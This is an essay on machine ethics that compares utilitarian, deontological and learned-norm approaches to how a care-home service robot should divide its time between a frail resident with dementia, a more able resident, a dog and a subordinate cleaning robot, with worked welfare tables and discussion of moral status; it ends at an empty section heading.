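# How a service robot should treat weaker agents: utilitarian, deontological and learned-norm accounts

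## The robot, the weaker parties and the case to be judged

A service robot is a robot that does useful tasks for people outside industrial production, for example in a home, a hospital or a shop. Its time is limited, and usually more than one party could use its help. The robot must therefore decide whom to help and whom to leave waiting, and sometimes whether to use one party for another's benefit. The parties are often unequal. One may be a person with dementia, a child, an animal, or a simpler machine that carries out the robot's orders. To guide these choices, philosophers and engineers have mainly drawn on utilitarian ethics, deontological ethics, and norms that a machine learns from human judgement.

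### What service robots do and what directs them

ISO (2021), the international standards organisation, defines the service robot broadly, as one that "performs useful tasks for humans or equipment". The 2012 edition of its vocabulary excluded industrial automation from the definition, but the 2021 edition dropped that exclusion, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Definition Service Robots 2026*. The federation, the industry's trade body, still groups robots by what people use them for. One group covers robots that support people who need care at home or in home-like places such as retirement homes.

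Only 536 robots in that group were sold in 2024, out of close to 20.1 million service robots for consumers, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025). Almost 250,000 professional service robots were sold in 2025, by the federation's count in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), but nearly half of those move goods. Most care machines do one job. *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* (Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues, 2021) lists a robot that spoon-feeds people, one that moves patients from place to place, and others that remind old people to eat or take their medicine.

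Language models, which learn from large amounts of text and answer in words, let a single robot take on a wider range of tasks. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) paired a model that plans tasks in ordinary language with one that turns camera images and instructions into movement. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) announced the planner's successor, which can also coordinate several robots. In November 2026, Parada (2026) presented a newer movement model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*.

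Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* gives "clean up the table" as an example of an order that a planner can break into steps. Such a planner could also receive the order "spend the morning with the residents", which leaves open how much of the morning each resident should get.

### Machine ethics and Moor's four kinds of agent

Machine ethics is the study of which moral standards machines should act on and how to make them do so. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) adopts a definition that covers the consequences of machine behaviour for "human users and other machines". This definition leaves out animals, though they come up early in practice. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, starts with a robot vacuum cleaner that has a ladybird in its path. Ordinary models cannot take the insect's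 life into account, but there have been attempts to fit a prototype with a module that does. Eldercare raises harder questions, such as how often to remind someone to drink, or how long to wait before alerting relatives when a resident has not moved.

Much of the field uses a classification by the philosopher James Moor. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, separates machines and people by how ethics enters into what they do:

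- An *ethical impact agent* has good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An *implicit ethical agent* has moral considerations, usually about safety, built into its design. A cash machine that must pay out the right sum is one. There are bad ones too, such as a computer that a virus has turned into a sender of spam.
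- An *explicit ethical agent* picks out the morally relevant facts in a range of situations and works out what to do, including when principles conflict.
- A *full ethical agent* does the same and also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about things) and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

Moor thinks robot ethics should aim for explicit ethical agents. Machines may never achieve full ethical agency, and implicit agency is not enough for a machine that must decide whom to help first after a hurricane.

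Moor's scheme has critics. Misselhorn doubts that a watch or a cash machine is an agent, because its moral qualities come entirely from its designers or users. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines a moral agent. The roboticist Alan Winfield accepts the four kinds but thinks the steps between them are very unequal, with a huge gap before the last. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), Moor conceded that one machine can be of several kinds and that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may be a matter of degree.

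A care robot that stops whenever it touches a walking frame is, to that extent, an implicit agent. If it also weighs what each resident needs before choosing whom to sit with, it is an explicit one. A robot directed by a language model is harder to classify. Tolmeijer and colleagues count a machine as explicit when its moral premises appear directly in its programming or its reasoning. No programmer wrote out all the premises that a language model uses, and the reasons in its text output may not be the ones that produce the robot's movements.

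Misselhorn argues that moral responsibility requires free will and intentionality, which present machines lack, so the robot is not answerable for what it does. In practice, then, the question of how a robot should treat someone is about how the people who build and deploy it should make it behave.

### Programming a standard and learning one

Allen, Smit and Wallach drew the usual distinction between design methods in 2005. *Top-down* design turns an explicit moral theory into an algorithm. Vanderelst and Winfield, for example, gave a small humanoid robot a version of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, science-fiction rules that, in order of priority, forbid harm to humans, require obedience and require self-protection. Every few seconds, a "consequence engine" predicted the results of the robot's planned action and penalized any breach of a law, with the heaviest penalty for harm to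 a human. When it predicted a breach, the engine interrupted the plan and set a new goal. Nallur (2020) describes the experiment in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* and finds the result fragile because a small change in the code, even a typing error, could reverse the robot's priorities.

Top-down machines are predictable in situations their designers had in mind, but they run into trouble in others. A utilitarian program needs a limit on how far ahead to trace consequences, and a program of duties needs a way to rank conflicting rules. Pirni and colleagues add that no list of rules can cover situations that nobody foresaw.

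In *bottom-up* design, the machine learns how to behave from examples or from feedback on its actions, somewhat as a child does, without being given a moral theory. It may learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike those it learned from, and Misselhorn stresses how hard it is to reconstruct how it reached a particular decision. She concluded in 2022 that such designs belong in strictly controlled laboratory conditions. Even so, developers now plan robots' actions with models that learned most of their behaviour.

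*Hybrid* designs fix a framework of values in advance and use learning to adapt it to the setting. A care robot might have a fixed rule never to skip a resident's medicine but learn how many reminders that resident will tolerate. Designers can also combine the theories, for instance by having the robot follow duties and consider total welfare only when duties conflict.

Nallur found no consensus on which theory suits which domain. Three candidates matter most for the treatment of weaker parties.

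Utilitarianism judges conduct by the welfare it produces. In its simplest form, act utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, with everyone's welfare counted equally. Tolmeijer and colleagues examined 48 ethical machines, and nearly all of those that judged acts by their consequences used this form. The robot has to estimate how each available act would change the welfare of everyone it affects, then add up those changes.

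Deontology is the family of views on which morality requires some acts and forbids others, whatever their total results. Some duties come with a particular relationship, such as a parent's duties to a child. Others rest on the rights of the person they are owed to. The best known of these is the duty not to use another person merely as a means, which goes back to Immanuel Kant.

A learned norm is a standard of conduct that a system takes from examples, ratings or texts instead of from a stated theory. Nallur describes a norm for a machine as a constraint on behaviour that keeps order among several agents. A learned norm may not match any philosopher's theory. It may fit utilitarianism on one choice and deontology on the next, as people's judgements often do.

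### The care-home case

In the case to be judged, a care-home robot has six ten-minute sessions to divide between two residents each morning. A session might be conversation, a short walk or help with a puzzle. Ada is quick and talkative. She starts the morning at 16 on a scale of welfare and gains 3 with each session. Ben is frail and has dementia. He starts at 4 and gains 2 with each. If Ada gets *a* of the six sessions, she ends the morning at 16 + 3*a* and Ben ends it at 4 + 2(6 − *a*). The robot can divide the sessions in seven ways.

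| Sessions for Ada | Sessions for Ben | Ada ends at | Ben ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 34 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 31 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 28 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 25 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 22 | 12 |
| 1 | 5 | 19 | 14 |
| 0 | 6 | 16 | 16 |

Even with all six sessions, Ben only reaches the level at which Ada began.

Besides the sessions, the robot can bring Ben to the card table, because his company cheers Ada. It is unclear whether Ben enjoys this, and the outing has no number assigned to it. A dog also lives in the home, and a small cleaning robot takes the larger robot's orders.

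The numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy. Using them means assuming that a sixth session does Ada as much good as the first, and that one point of Ada's welfare counts as much as one point of Ben's. Real measurements would be harder to get, and philosophers disagree about what to measure. Pirni and colleagues list happiness, pleasure, preferences and length of life among the candidates, and ask how far into the future a robot should look. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, which weights each year of life by the person's health. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that the choice of measure can change the outcome, and that adding people's scores together may be inappropriate even when each score is sound.

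The choice of measure affects how well the robot can judge Ada's and Ben's welfare. If it relies on what residents tell it, it will have detailed information about Ada but little about Ben. If it relies on smiles and restlessness instead, it may judge Ben's welfare better, but it will miss any wants he doesn't show.

### Three senses of "weaker"

People call a party weaker for at least three reasons. It may have less skill at the task, less power to refuse or complain, or less cognitive capacity, meaning less ability to understand, remember and plan. In the care home, a party that is weaker in one of these ways is not always weaker in the others.

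| Party | Skill | Power to refuse or complain | Cognitive capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Good at cards and conversation | High: she can say no, and tell the staff | High |
| Ben | Low at most daily tasks | Partial: he can pull away, but may not be able to report what happened | Reduced by dementia |
| The dog | High at some things, such as following a scent | Partial: it can growl or leave the room | Well below a typical adult human's |
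| The cleaning robot | High at floors | None: it carries out the orders it gets | Very little |

The cleaning robot is probably better at cleaning floors than the service robot that commands it, but it cannot refuse commands. If a stroke left a resident unable to move or speak but with an intact mind, that resident would understand as much as Ada and be almost as powerless as the cleaning robot. Ben understands less than that resident but can resist more, because he can push the service robot's arm away. His standing may also change during the day if he thinks more clearly in the morning than in the evening.

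Each sense of "weaker" creates a different danger. A party with low skill needs more help to reach the same result. A party that cannot refuse or complain cannot stop the robot, and the staff's records will not show when something goes wrong. Reduced understanding makes agreement doubtful, because when the robot proposes cards, Ben may nod without understanding the proposal. Moor notes that a person may justifiably want to choose her own next meal even if a robot is competent to choose it for her. Ada can insist on choosing, but Ben may also want to choose and be unable to insist.

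How weak a party is does not settle whether it is a moral patient, a being whose interests count for their own sake.

### Neglect and use

Neglect is withholding help or attention that a party needs and the robot could give. Pirni and colleagues discuss the political theorist Joan Tronto's account of care, in which noticing a need comes before meeting it, and ignoring other people's needs is a moral evil. The robot can neglect Ben by failing to notice that he needs company, which is likely if it responds to requests and Ben makes none. It can also notice his need and go to Ada anyway.

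The definition does not specify when neglect is wrong. With six sessions and two residents, each session given to one is unavailable to the other, so the answer depends largely on what "needs" means. Ada, at 16, would certainly gain from another ten minutes, but it is less clear that she needs them.

To use a party is to make it serve as a means to a goal. If the robot brings Ben to the card table so that his company will cheer Ada, it uses him, because the plan depends on his being there. If it gives Ada all six sessions, it does not use him, because that plan would work just as well if he lived elsewhere. Use is often harmless, as when the robot waits for a nurse to open a door. It is also compatible with good care, since Ben could have a full share of the sessions on the same morning that he fills a seat at the card table.

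The terms "neglect" and "use" apply to the other parties as well. The robot neglects the dog if it rolls past an empty water bowl it could fill, and uses the dog if it calls the animal over to calm an agitated resident. It uses the cleaning robot all day. Whether it could also neglect the cleaning robot depends on whether a machine with a flat battery needs anything in the sense that matters to ethics.

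## Does lesser ability weaken a moral claim?

The cleaning robot's flat battery matters morally for the robot's own sake only if the robot is a moral patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* calls this having moral status. The dog has moral status if there is a reason to spare it pain that does not depend on how the pain affects anyone else. A resident's walking frame matters a good deal, but only because the resident matters.

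For a utilitarian, a being has moral status if its pleasures, pains and other interests count towards the total. Most other philosophers think that moral status also gives people reasons to act for the being's sake, even when the total would be higher if they didn't, and that ignoring those reasons wrongs the being. Many of them recognise a highest grade, *full moral status*, which ordinary adults have. It brings a very strong presumption against killing, hurting or experimenting on someone. Some philosophers add strong reasons to help and to share things fairly. A farmer need not be fair in dividing feed between cows and chickens, but a robot with six sessions to give may have to be fair to Ada and Ben.

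### Three grounds of moral status

One possible ground for a moral claim is *sentience*, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, name Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer as the classic defenders of this view. In *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard summarises Singer as reasoning that a being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, while a being that cannot suffer has no interests. The accompanying principle of equal consideration of interests holds that the same amount of suffering counts the same, whoever suffers it.

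Equal consideration does not require equal treatment. The dog has no interest in puzzles, so a robot slights neither of them by giving Ben a puzzle and the dog a walk. But if a door pinched Ben's hand and the dog's paw, and both hurt equally, the robot would have equal reason to stop each pain.

Kant bases moral status on *rational agency*, the capacity to set one's own ends by reasoning about what to do. Beings that have it deserve respect, and others may treat beings that lack it as mere means. Kant allows no lower grade of moral status, so a being without this capacity has none.

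Other philosophers appeal to *relationship or membership*. Eva Kittay holds that being someone's child is enough for full moral status, whatever the child can or cannot do. Others appeal to membership in the human species or in a human community. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel have taken a relational approach to robots. According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, Gunkel denies that any property, including sentience, grounds moral status, and looks instead at how people respond to others and take responsibility for them.

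| Ground | Ben | The dog | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Has status | Has status | Has none unless it can feel |
| Rational agency | In doubt if his dementia is severe | Has none | Has none |
| Relationship or membership | Has status, as someone's child and as a human being | Has status on some versions, as a member of the household | Has status only if people's dealings with a machine can be enough |

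Only rational agency makes Ben's status depend on an ability that he is losing.

### The argument from marginal cases

The argument from marginal cases is an objection to the idea that the capacity to reason gives every human being a moral standing that animals lack. Most people believe that all humans have this standing, and the capacity to reason looks like a good explanation for it.

1. Suppose that animals lack full moral status because they cannot reason.
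2. Then any being that cannot reason lacks full moral status.
3. Some human beings cannot reason. Infants cannot do it yet, and some people with very severe cognitive disabilities never will.
4. So those human beings lack full moral status.
5. But they do have it.
6. So the inability to reason cannot be what excludes animals.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* uses medical research to illustrate the inconsistency. Scientists use large numbers of chimpanzees and other primates in painful and often lethal experiments. But they may not enrol a cognitively disabled person in risky research unless that person is likely to benefit, even if the person understands the research no better than a chimpanzee would.

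The argument does not show which practice should change. Jeff McMahan, who accepts much of it, thinks that beliefs about animals need more revision than beliefs about disabled people. Other philosophers are more certain that all humans are equal than they are of any argument against it. Some critics, including Kittay, find the comparison with animals offensive and unnecessary. Kittay also sees no reason to assume that anyone fits the description in the third step.

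Defenders of the ordinary view usually look for some other difference between humans and animals, such as species membership, which covers every human being. Reason is normal for humans, and a human who lacks it still belongs to a reasoning kind. Korsgaard (2022) gives a version of this reply in *Précis of fellow creatures*, though she does not think that only humans have moral standing. She argues that infancy is a stage of life, not a kind of being, and that a person with dementia is a rational being whose reason no longer works as it should.

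The usual answer is that species membership depends on biological facts such as parentage and DNA, and it is unclear why the abilities of other members should decide how to treat one who lacks them. McMahan imagines a group of chimpanzees with artificially enhanced minds. If these "Superchimps" came to outnumber ordinary chimpanzees, reasoning would become normal for the species, and ordinary chimpanzees would gain status without having changed. Korsgaard's version seems to escape this example because it depends on how the individual is built rather than on what most of its kind can do. Korsgaard would still have to explain why a being that is built to reason but cannot has a stronger claim than one that was never going to reason.

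The appeal to *potential* works best for infants, who will reason one day. Joel Feinberg objected that a potential president of the United States has no right to command the army, so a potential reasoner need not have a reasoner's rights. The appeal also doesn't cover people whose impairment is permanent, such as Ben, who is losing the capacity to reason. Shelly Kagan and Jonathan Surovell have proposed that beings who once had typical human capacities, or could have had them, are the moral equals of those who have them now, which would include Ben. David DeGrazia asks in reply why bad luck should confer moral status.

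A third defence rests on *relationship*. T. M. Scanlon argues that the tie of birth is a strong reason for human beings to give the same status to everyone born of humans. But this reason applies only to those who share the tie, so an intelligent Martian, in McMahan's example, would not have it. A robot is in much the same position, since it is nobody's kin, and the tie could guide its conduct only through the people who design and run it. Requiring an actual family bond would also leave residents whose relatives have died or stopped visiting the least protected, while accepting living together as enough would include the dog.

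The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of these grounds finds that none fully explains why all conscious humans should have a status that most animals lack. Its companion entry on cognitive disability suggests a practical alternative: presume that every human being has full moral status, and perhaps let no evidence overturn the presumption. Observers tend to underestimate people with cognitive impairments, and wrongly denying someone's status does terrible harm. People also often become more responsive when others treat them as able to respond. The presumption suits a care robot better than the theories do, because applying the theories would require the robot to judge Ben's mind from what its cameras and microphones pick up. But Ben's status would then depend partly on the tests being poor, and he might lose it if they improved.

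Dementia, unlike lifelong disability, can create a conflict between a person's present preferences and those he held before the condition began. Suppose Ben disliked card games all his life but now, with dementia, seems content at the card table. Philosophers disagree about how much authority his earlier preferences should have over his present ones, so a robot with information about both would still need a way to decide which to follow.

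### Kant and Korsgaard on animals

Kant thought that animals cannot make or follow moral laws, and so do not belong to the community whose members owe each other duties. He still condemned cruelty to them. In a passage that *Korsgaard on animals and ethics* quotes, he considers a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work. Kant says the man fails in no duty to the dog, "for the dog cannot judge", but damages the humanity he ought to show to other people, because someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards humans as well. In another passage, found in *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* (2018), he calls a dog's long and faithful service "an analogue of merit" and argues that a master who looks after the dog to the end practises what he owes to human beings.

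Korsgaard separates two claims in this view. The first is that people owe it to themselves, not to animals, to treat animals kindly. The second is that they owe it to themselves because cruelty to animals makes them worse at being good to people. She thinks the second claim is incoherent because, if animals are enough like humans for someone to be cruel to them, whatever makes cruelty to humans wrong makes cruelty to animals wrong too. Camenzind (2021) reports in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn* that Kantians have nevertheless continued to defend the indirect view.

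Kant's reasoning also applies poorly to robots. A robot has no kindness to lose, so ignoring the dog cannot harden it. The argument could apply only to the people who build the robot, give it orders or watch it work. If the robot passes the dog's empty water bowl when nobody is around, it is hard to say whose character suffers, except perhaps that of a designer who knowingly left the dog's needs out of the design.

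Korsgaard's *Fellow Creatures* (2018) keeps Kant's method but reaches a different result. Suppose Ada decides to go for a walk because it would be good for her. She treats the walk as worth pursuing, and she expects other people not to obstruct her and perhaps to help. Korsgaard argues that Ada is then making two claims. As a being who can reason, she claims a say in the rules that others must respect. As a creature for whom things can go well or badly, she claims that her good should matter to others simply because it is somebody's good. The second claim does not depend on her ability to reason, and things can go well or badly for the dog too, so Ada cannot consistently make this claim for herself and refuse it to the dog.

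A Kantian can reply that the two claims are one, and that Ada's good obligates others only because a reasoning being has chosen it. This reply is less convincing when Ada is in pain. She then expects help because it hurts, whether or not she has reasoned her way to wanting relief.

The dog cannot take on duties in return, so Korsgaard accepts that relations with animals differ from relations with people. But others may not sacrifice its good, and she concludes that painful experiments on animals are wrong whatever they might cure. She allows people to keep animals and make them work only if this is compatible with the animals' good and institutions do not leave them wholly at the mercy of individuals. By that standard, the robot may call the dog over to calm an agitated resident if the dog likes the company and can leave.

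Korsgaard and Singer both give the dog moral standing, but Singer thinks its pain is bad in itself, while Korsgaard thinks the pain is bad because it is bad for the dog. She therefore doubts that the pains of different creatures add up to something worse, since no single creature suffers them all.

### Worse harms and higher status

Greater mental capacity may make a harm worse for the being that suffers it, or it may entitle that being to more consideration for the same harm. These two claims are easy to confuse. Singer and McMahan both think that death is far worse for an ordinary adult than for a rabbit, because the adult loses more. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this gives a stronger reason to save the adult even if the two have the same moral status. McMahan also thinks that their status differs, but he argues for that separately.

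Greater capacity can ease suffering as well as add to it. Korsgaard notes that people can add to their pain by dwelling on it or resenting it, but that an animal cannot know when its pain will end or that the treatment will do it good. Similarly, when a nurse in the care home changes a dressing, Ada knows why it hurts and that it will soon be over. Ben may know neither, so the same two minutes could be much worse for him. A cancelled outing may spoil Ada's week but not bother Ben if he has forgotten the promise. The dog probably minds a locked door more than either of them, since nobody can explain to it that the floor is wet.

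The harm of death is harder to compare. Some utilitarians hold that death does not matter to an animal because it has no idea of its own future and so no desire to go on living. Korsgaard replies that many animals remember and learn, that a pet's life can go well or badly as a whole, and that death takes everything the animal has.

Whether greater capacity earns greater consideration depends on how moral status varies with capacity. On a *scalar* view, more capacity brings more status. Cleverer people would then have a stronger right not to be killed, and Ben's status could drop from morning to evening as his mind became less clear. On a *threshold* view, everyone above a certain level has the same status, however far above it they are. Few philosophers would place people with mild or moderate cognitive disabilities below the threshold, so Ben has the same status as Ada unless his dementia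 is very advanced. The weakness of this view is that a small difference in ability at the threshold makes a very large difference in protection.

In the care-home case, Ada's 3 points a session and Ben's 2 measure only how much each of them benefits. If Ben gets less out of a conversation because of his dementia, his 2 points already reflect that. A designer who then halved his points because he understands less would score each of his sessions as 1 and count the dementia twice. Equal consideration rules this out, and so does a threshold view if Ben is above the threshold. A robot could have this bias even if nobody programmed it in, since there is evidence that language models give weight to cognitive capacity.

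### Sentience, personhood and the cleaning robot

Neither claim about capacity entitles the cleaning robot to anything unless it has moral status. Supporters of the sentience test hold that this depends on whether it can suffer. Butlin and Lappas (2025) give a simple argument for the test in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*: suffering is against the interests of any being that can experience it, and people have a duty to such beings to reduce their suffering where possible. Consciousness alone may not be enough, because a system could have experiences without any of them feeling good or bad.

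Nobody can measure sentience directly. In 2023 Butlin and colleagues drew up fourteen indicators of consciousness from theories in neuroscience, and found no AI system with more than a few of them. They assumed that consciousness depends on performing the right computations. The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects that assumption and argues that only living things can be conscious. A floor-cleaning robot is unlikely to be conscious on either view. Some robot vacuum cleaners alert their owners when they need power, but manufacturers program that alert, and it is no evidence that the robot feels anything when its battery runs low.

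In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) hold that a system merits moral consideration if the evidence leaves a non-negligible probability that it has interests of its own. That probability is likely small enough to ignore for the cleaning robot, but harder to dismiss for a service robot that contains a language model. Butlin and Lappas report that the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance of conscious successors to language models within a decade at 25% or more. The service robot, which gives the orders, is therefore more likely than the cleaning robot to have a moral claim.

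Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a machine could have a much higher standing without feeling anything. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who defined a person as anyone with two "moral powers". The first is a capacity for a sense of justice, meaning the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and act from them. The second is a capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, roughly a view of what makes life worthwhile. Rawls took these powers to be necessary and sufficient for counting as a full and equal member of society in questions of political justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar find nothing in either power that requires feeling, so an AI system without sentience could in principle be a person. They do not think that any present system has these powers, or that future systems will acquire them unless designed to.

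One objection is that a machine that keeps to fair terms, justifies its proposals to others and pursues its own ends would only imitate understanding. One reply is that such a machine already does everything cooperation requires, so it is unclear what real understanding would add. This reply will persuade someone who agrees with Rawls that the role of personhood is to make fair cooperation possible. It has much less force against Singer, who does not base moral claims on the ability to cooperate.

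It also seems odd to say that anything could be good for a system that feels nothing. They reply that, for Rawls, a citizen's claims come from having chosen certain ends, not from how it feels to reach them. A machine devoted to scientific research could use money to buy computing power, much as a human scientist could. They also argue that the machine's values aren't disqualified because its developers trained them into it, since upbringing shapes people's values too and what matters is being able to revise them.

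Someone who finds the conclusion absurd could add sentience to Rawls's list. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out the awkward result that a machine with both powers would then go at once from the status of a chair to that of a citizen if it gained no more feeling than a shrimp has. Another option is to give up Rawls's conception of the person, which Lazar briefly defended in earlier work. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively prefer to accept artificial persons and work out different rights and duties for them.

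The cleaning robot is no closer to qualifying, since it has no view of a worthwhile life and cannot propose fair terms. A more serious difficulty is that the standard leaves the place of people with severe cognitive disabilities uncertain, even though it might admit a very capable machine. Rawls said that having the capacity is enough, even before a person develops it, which covers children, but he put off the other cases. Kittay, Martha Nussbaum and others find this inadequate. Theories that base justice on mutual advantage have similar trouble with anyone who has little to offer. However, Rawls's standard covers only political justice. He thought that people owe animals compassion although animals lack both powers, so failing the test would not leave Ben without any claim.

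### LADYBIRD and the choice of whom to detect

Before a robot can apply any of these tests, it has to detect that someone is there. *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) describes a design for a robot vacuum cleaner that spares certain insects. The robot follows a decision tree, checking first whether something is in its path, then whether it is an animal, and then how big it is. The robot could suck up a ladybird but not a cat, so it stops for the ladybird and, if necessary, informs the user. To recognise a ladybird, it looks for the right colour and measures the spots, then compares the whole shape with known species to rule out other red, spotted things, such as a piece of pizza.

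Bendel annotates the branches of the tree with the moral, economic or safety reasons for each choice. The robot spares ladybirds because they are harmless, people like them, some countries regard them as lucky, and they eat aphids. Most of these reasons concern human liking or convenience, so they protect the ladybird without giving it moral status. Spiders get less protection, though there is no obvious reason to think that they feel less than ladybirds. Some owners vacuum them up, and Bendel's design makes an exception to suit those owners, which he admits contradicts the animal-friendly idea.

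Bendel thinks the owner's own moral standards are enough for such a machine in a private house, even if others do not share them. Buyers can choose a model that matches their standards, just as they can choose organic food. That may be acceptable when only beetles are at risk, but in a care home the management buys the robot and the residents and the dog are at risk. Bendel himself says that sorting and evaluating humans raises moral problems that sorting insects does not.

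The designers of the care-home robot make the same kind of choice when they decide what its sensors should detect. If its vision system sorts everything into residents, staff and obstacles, the dog counts as an obstacle. The robot will steer round the dog but never take the dog's thirst into account, whether its program is utilitarian or Kantian. The robot can overlook Ben in a similar way if it finds residents who need help by listening for speech.

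## Utilitarian reasoning: when the total favours neglect or use

Once a robot has detected everyone it could affect, act utilitarianism tells it to choose the act with the highest expected sum of welfare. The expected welfare of an act *a* is

EW(*a*) = Σᵢ Σₒ P(*o* | *a*) × *w*ᵢ(*o*)

where *o* is a possible outcome, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the robot does *a*, and *w*ᵢ(*o*) is the welfare of party *i* in that outcome. Suppose a walk in the garden has a 70% chance of raising Ben's welfare by 3 and a 30% chance of frightening him and lowering it by 1. Its expected value for him is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.8, a little less than the 2 points he gets from an ordinary session. The robot does the same for everyone else the walk would affect, and adds up the results.

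This sum includes a term for the dog just as it does for Ada, and nothing in the formula refers to how well off a party already is, how clever it is, or whether the act uses it.

Someone still has to decide what counts as welfare and how far ahead to look. *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) finds many "free variables" in consequentialism, the wider family of theories that judge acts by their results. People's intuitions about how to set these variables conflict, which is a problem for anyone building a machine on such a theory.

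### Jeremy and the Utilibot

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe Jeremy, a working program named after Bentham that calculates a utilitarian total for each possible act. The user enters an act and the name of a person it would affect, then chooses one of five grades of pleasure or displeasure, which Jeremy converts to a number from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable). The user also rates the effect as very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). After the user has done this for every person and every act, Jeremy multiplies each pleasure score by its likelihood, adds up the products for each act and displays the act with the highest total, or all the top-scoring acts if there is a tie.

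A fuller calculation would multiply the intensity, duration and probability of each person's pleasure. Jeremy leaves out duration to keep the input simple, so a minute of discomfort can count as much as a week of it.

A less obvious drawback of Jeremy's likelihood setting is that it lowers the scores of people who, like Ben, are hard to read. If a session would very likely please Ada a great deal, it scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 for her. A nurse who thinks Ben would find it somewhat pleasurable, but isn't sure, would enter 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Her doubt could just as well mean that he enjoys it more than he shows, but Jeremy counts it only as a chance that he gets no pleasure. The general formula avoids this because it can include outcomes better than the nurse's best guess.

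Jeremy advises people and does not control a robot. Anderson and colleagues concluded that a machine could follow utilitarianism at least as well as a person with the same information, since it would calculate strictly, favour nobody and consider every option. They still gave up the theory because it could permit killing one person to save five, and they wanted one that agrees with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They turned to several duties, with a learned principle for settling conflicts between them.

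Cloos (2005), in *The Utilibot Project*, went further on paper, with a design for a utilitarian home robot that he did not build. Its main tool is the Bayesian network, a map of causes and effects that attaches probabilities to the links and revises its estimates as new readings come in. The design has four parts:

1. The *User Network* estimates the state of a person's health. It starts from a medical questionnaire and then takes readings such as heart rhythm and blood pressure from a wearable monitor. It might estimate, for instance, how likely a stroke is in someone with high blood pressure and numbness.
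2. The *Environment Network* does the same for hazards in the house, such as the probability of a fall when the kitchen floor is wet.
3. The *Decision Network* combines both with the tasks the robot could do and gives each possible outcome a utility, from −1000 for death to +1000 for ideal vital signs. A fever of 104°F might get −800.
4. The *Planner* looks for the course of action with the highest expected utility over a whole sequence of decisions. It would have the robot mop when the user is least likely to walk through the kitchen, or ask first.

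Critics had objected that a machine cannot use utilitarianism, because nobody can work out every consequence of every act for everyone for all time. Cloos replies that most utilitarians use total utility as the standard for whether an act is right, but do not require anyone to calculate it before acting, so a robot may use whatever method estimates it most closely.

The first Utilibot would look after one person, so it would never have to choose between people. Cloos adds a second person only in the third version, and suggests in a single paragraph that it could borrow tools from game theory. The first version would help Ben in one respect, since a monitor can detect his racing heart even if he can't describe it, but loneliness hardly shows in vital signs. The second version would measure pleasure and pain, partly with a questionnaire that Ben might be unable to complete.

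### Dividing the six sessions

In the care-home case, the two residents' total welfare is 32 + *a*, where *a* is the number of the six sessions that Ada gets. Each session moved from Ben to Ada adds one point, so the total is 32 if Ben gets all six, 35 if they split them equally, and 38 if Ada gets all six. To maximise the total, the robot must give Ada all six sessions every morning for as long as the numbers stay the same.

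The size of Ada's advantage doesn't matter. If she gained 2.1 from each session instead of 3, Ben would still get nothing. His lower starting level doesn't matter either, because the starting levels of 16 and 4 add the same 20 points to every option.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that Ada's sixth session does her as much good as her first. Suppose instead that her gains fall from 3 in the first session to 2.5, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and then 0 in the sixth, while Ben still gains 2 every time.

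| Sessions for Ada | Sessions for Ben | Ada ends at | Ben ends at | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 24.5 | 4 | 28.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 24.5 | 6 | 30.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| 3 | 3 | 23 | 10 | 33 |
| 2 | 4 | 21.5 | 12 | **33.5** |
| 1 | 5 | 19 | 14 | 33 |
| 0 | 6 | 16 | 16 | 32 |

The robot can find the best division by giving each session to whoever would gain more from it. Ada's first two sessions are worth 3 and 2.5 to her, more than the 2 Ben would gain from a session, but her third is worth only 1.5. So Ada gets two sessions and Ben gets the other four.

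These numbers are more realistic, since most people tire of company after a while. The numbers also show the theory at its best. A robot that goes to Ada a third time while Ben sits alone acts wrongly, even though Ben has asked for nothing and nobody has promised him anything. Utilitarianism draws no line in principle between harming someone and failing to help, so it is stricter about neglect than many rival theories. It protects animals in the same way, even if they have no rights or advocate, provided the robot knows what they need. Filling the dog's water bowl takes the robot a minute and may spare the dog hours of thirst, which is probably worth more than an extra minute of anyone's conversation.

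Still, Ben gets his four sessions only because he gains more from them at the margin. If he had started the morning at 40, the robot would have divided the time the same way.

### Sen's objection and the utility monster

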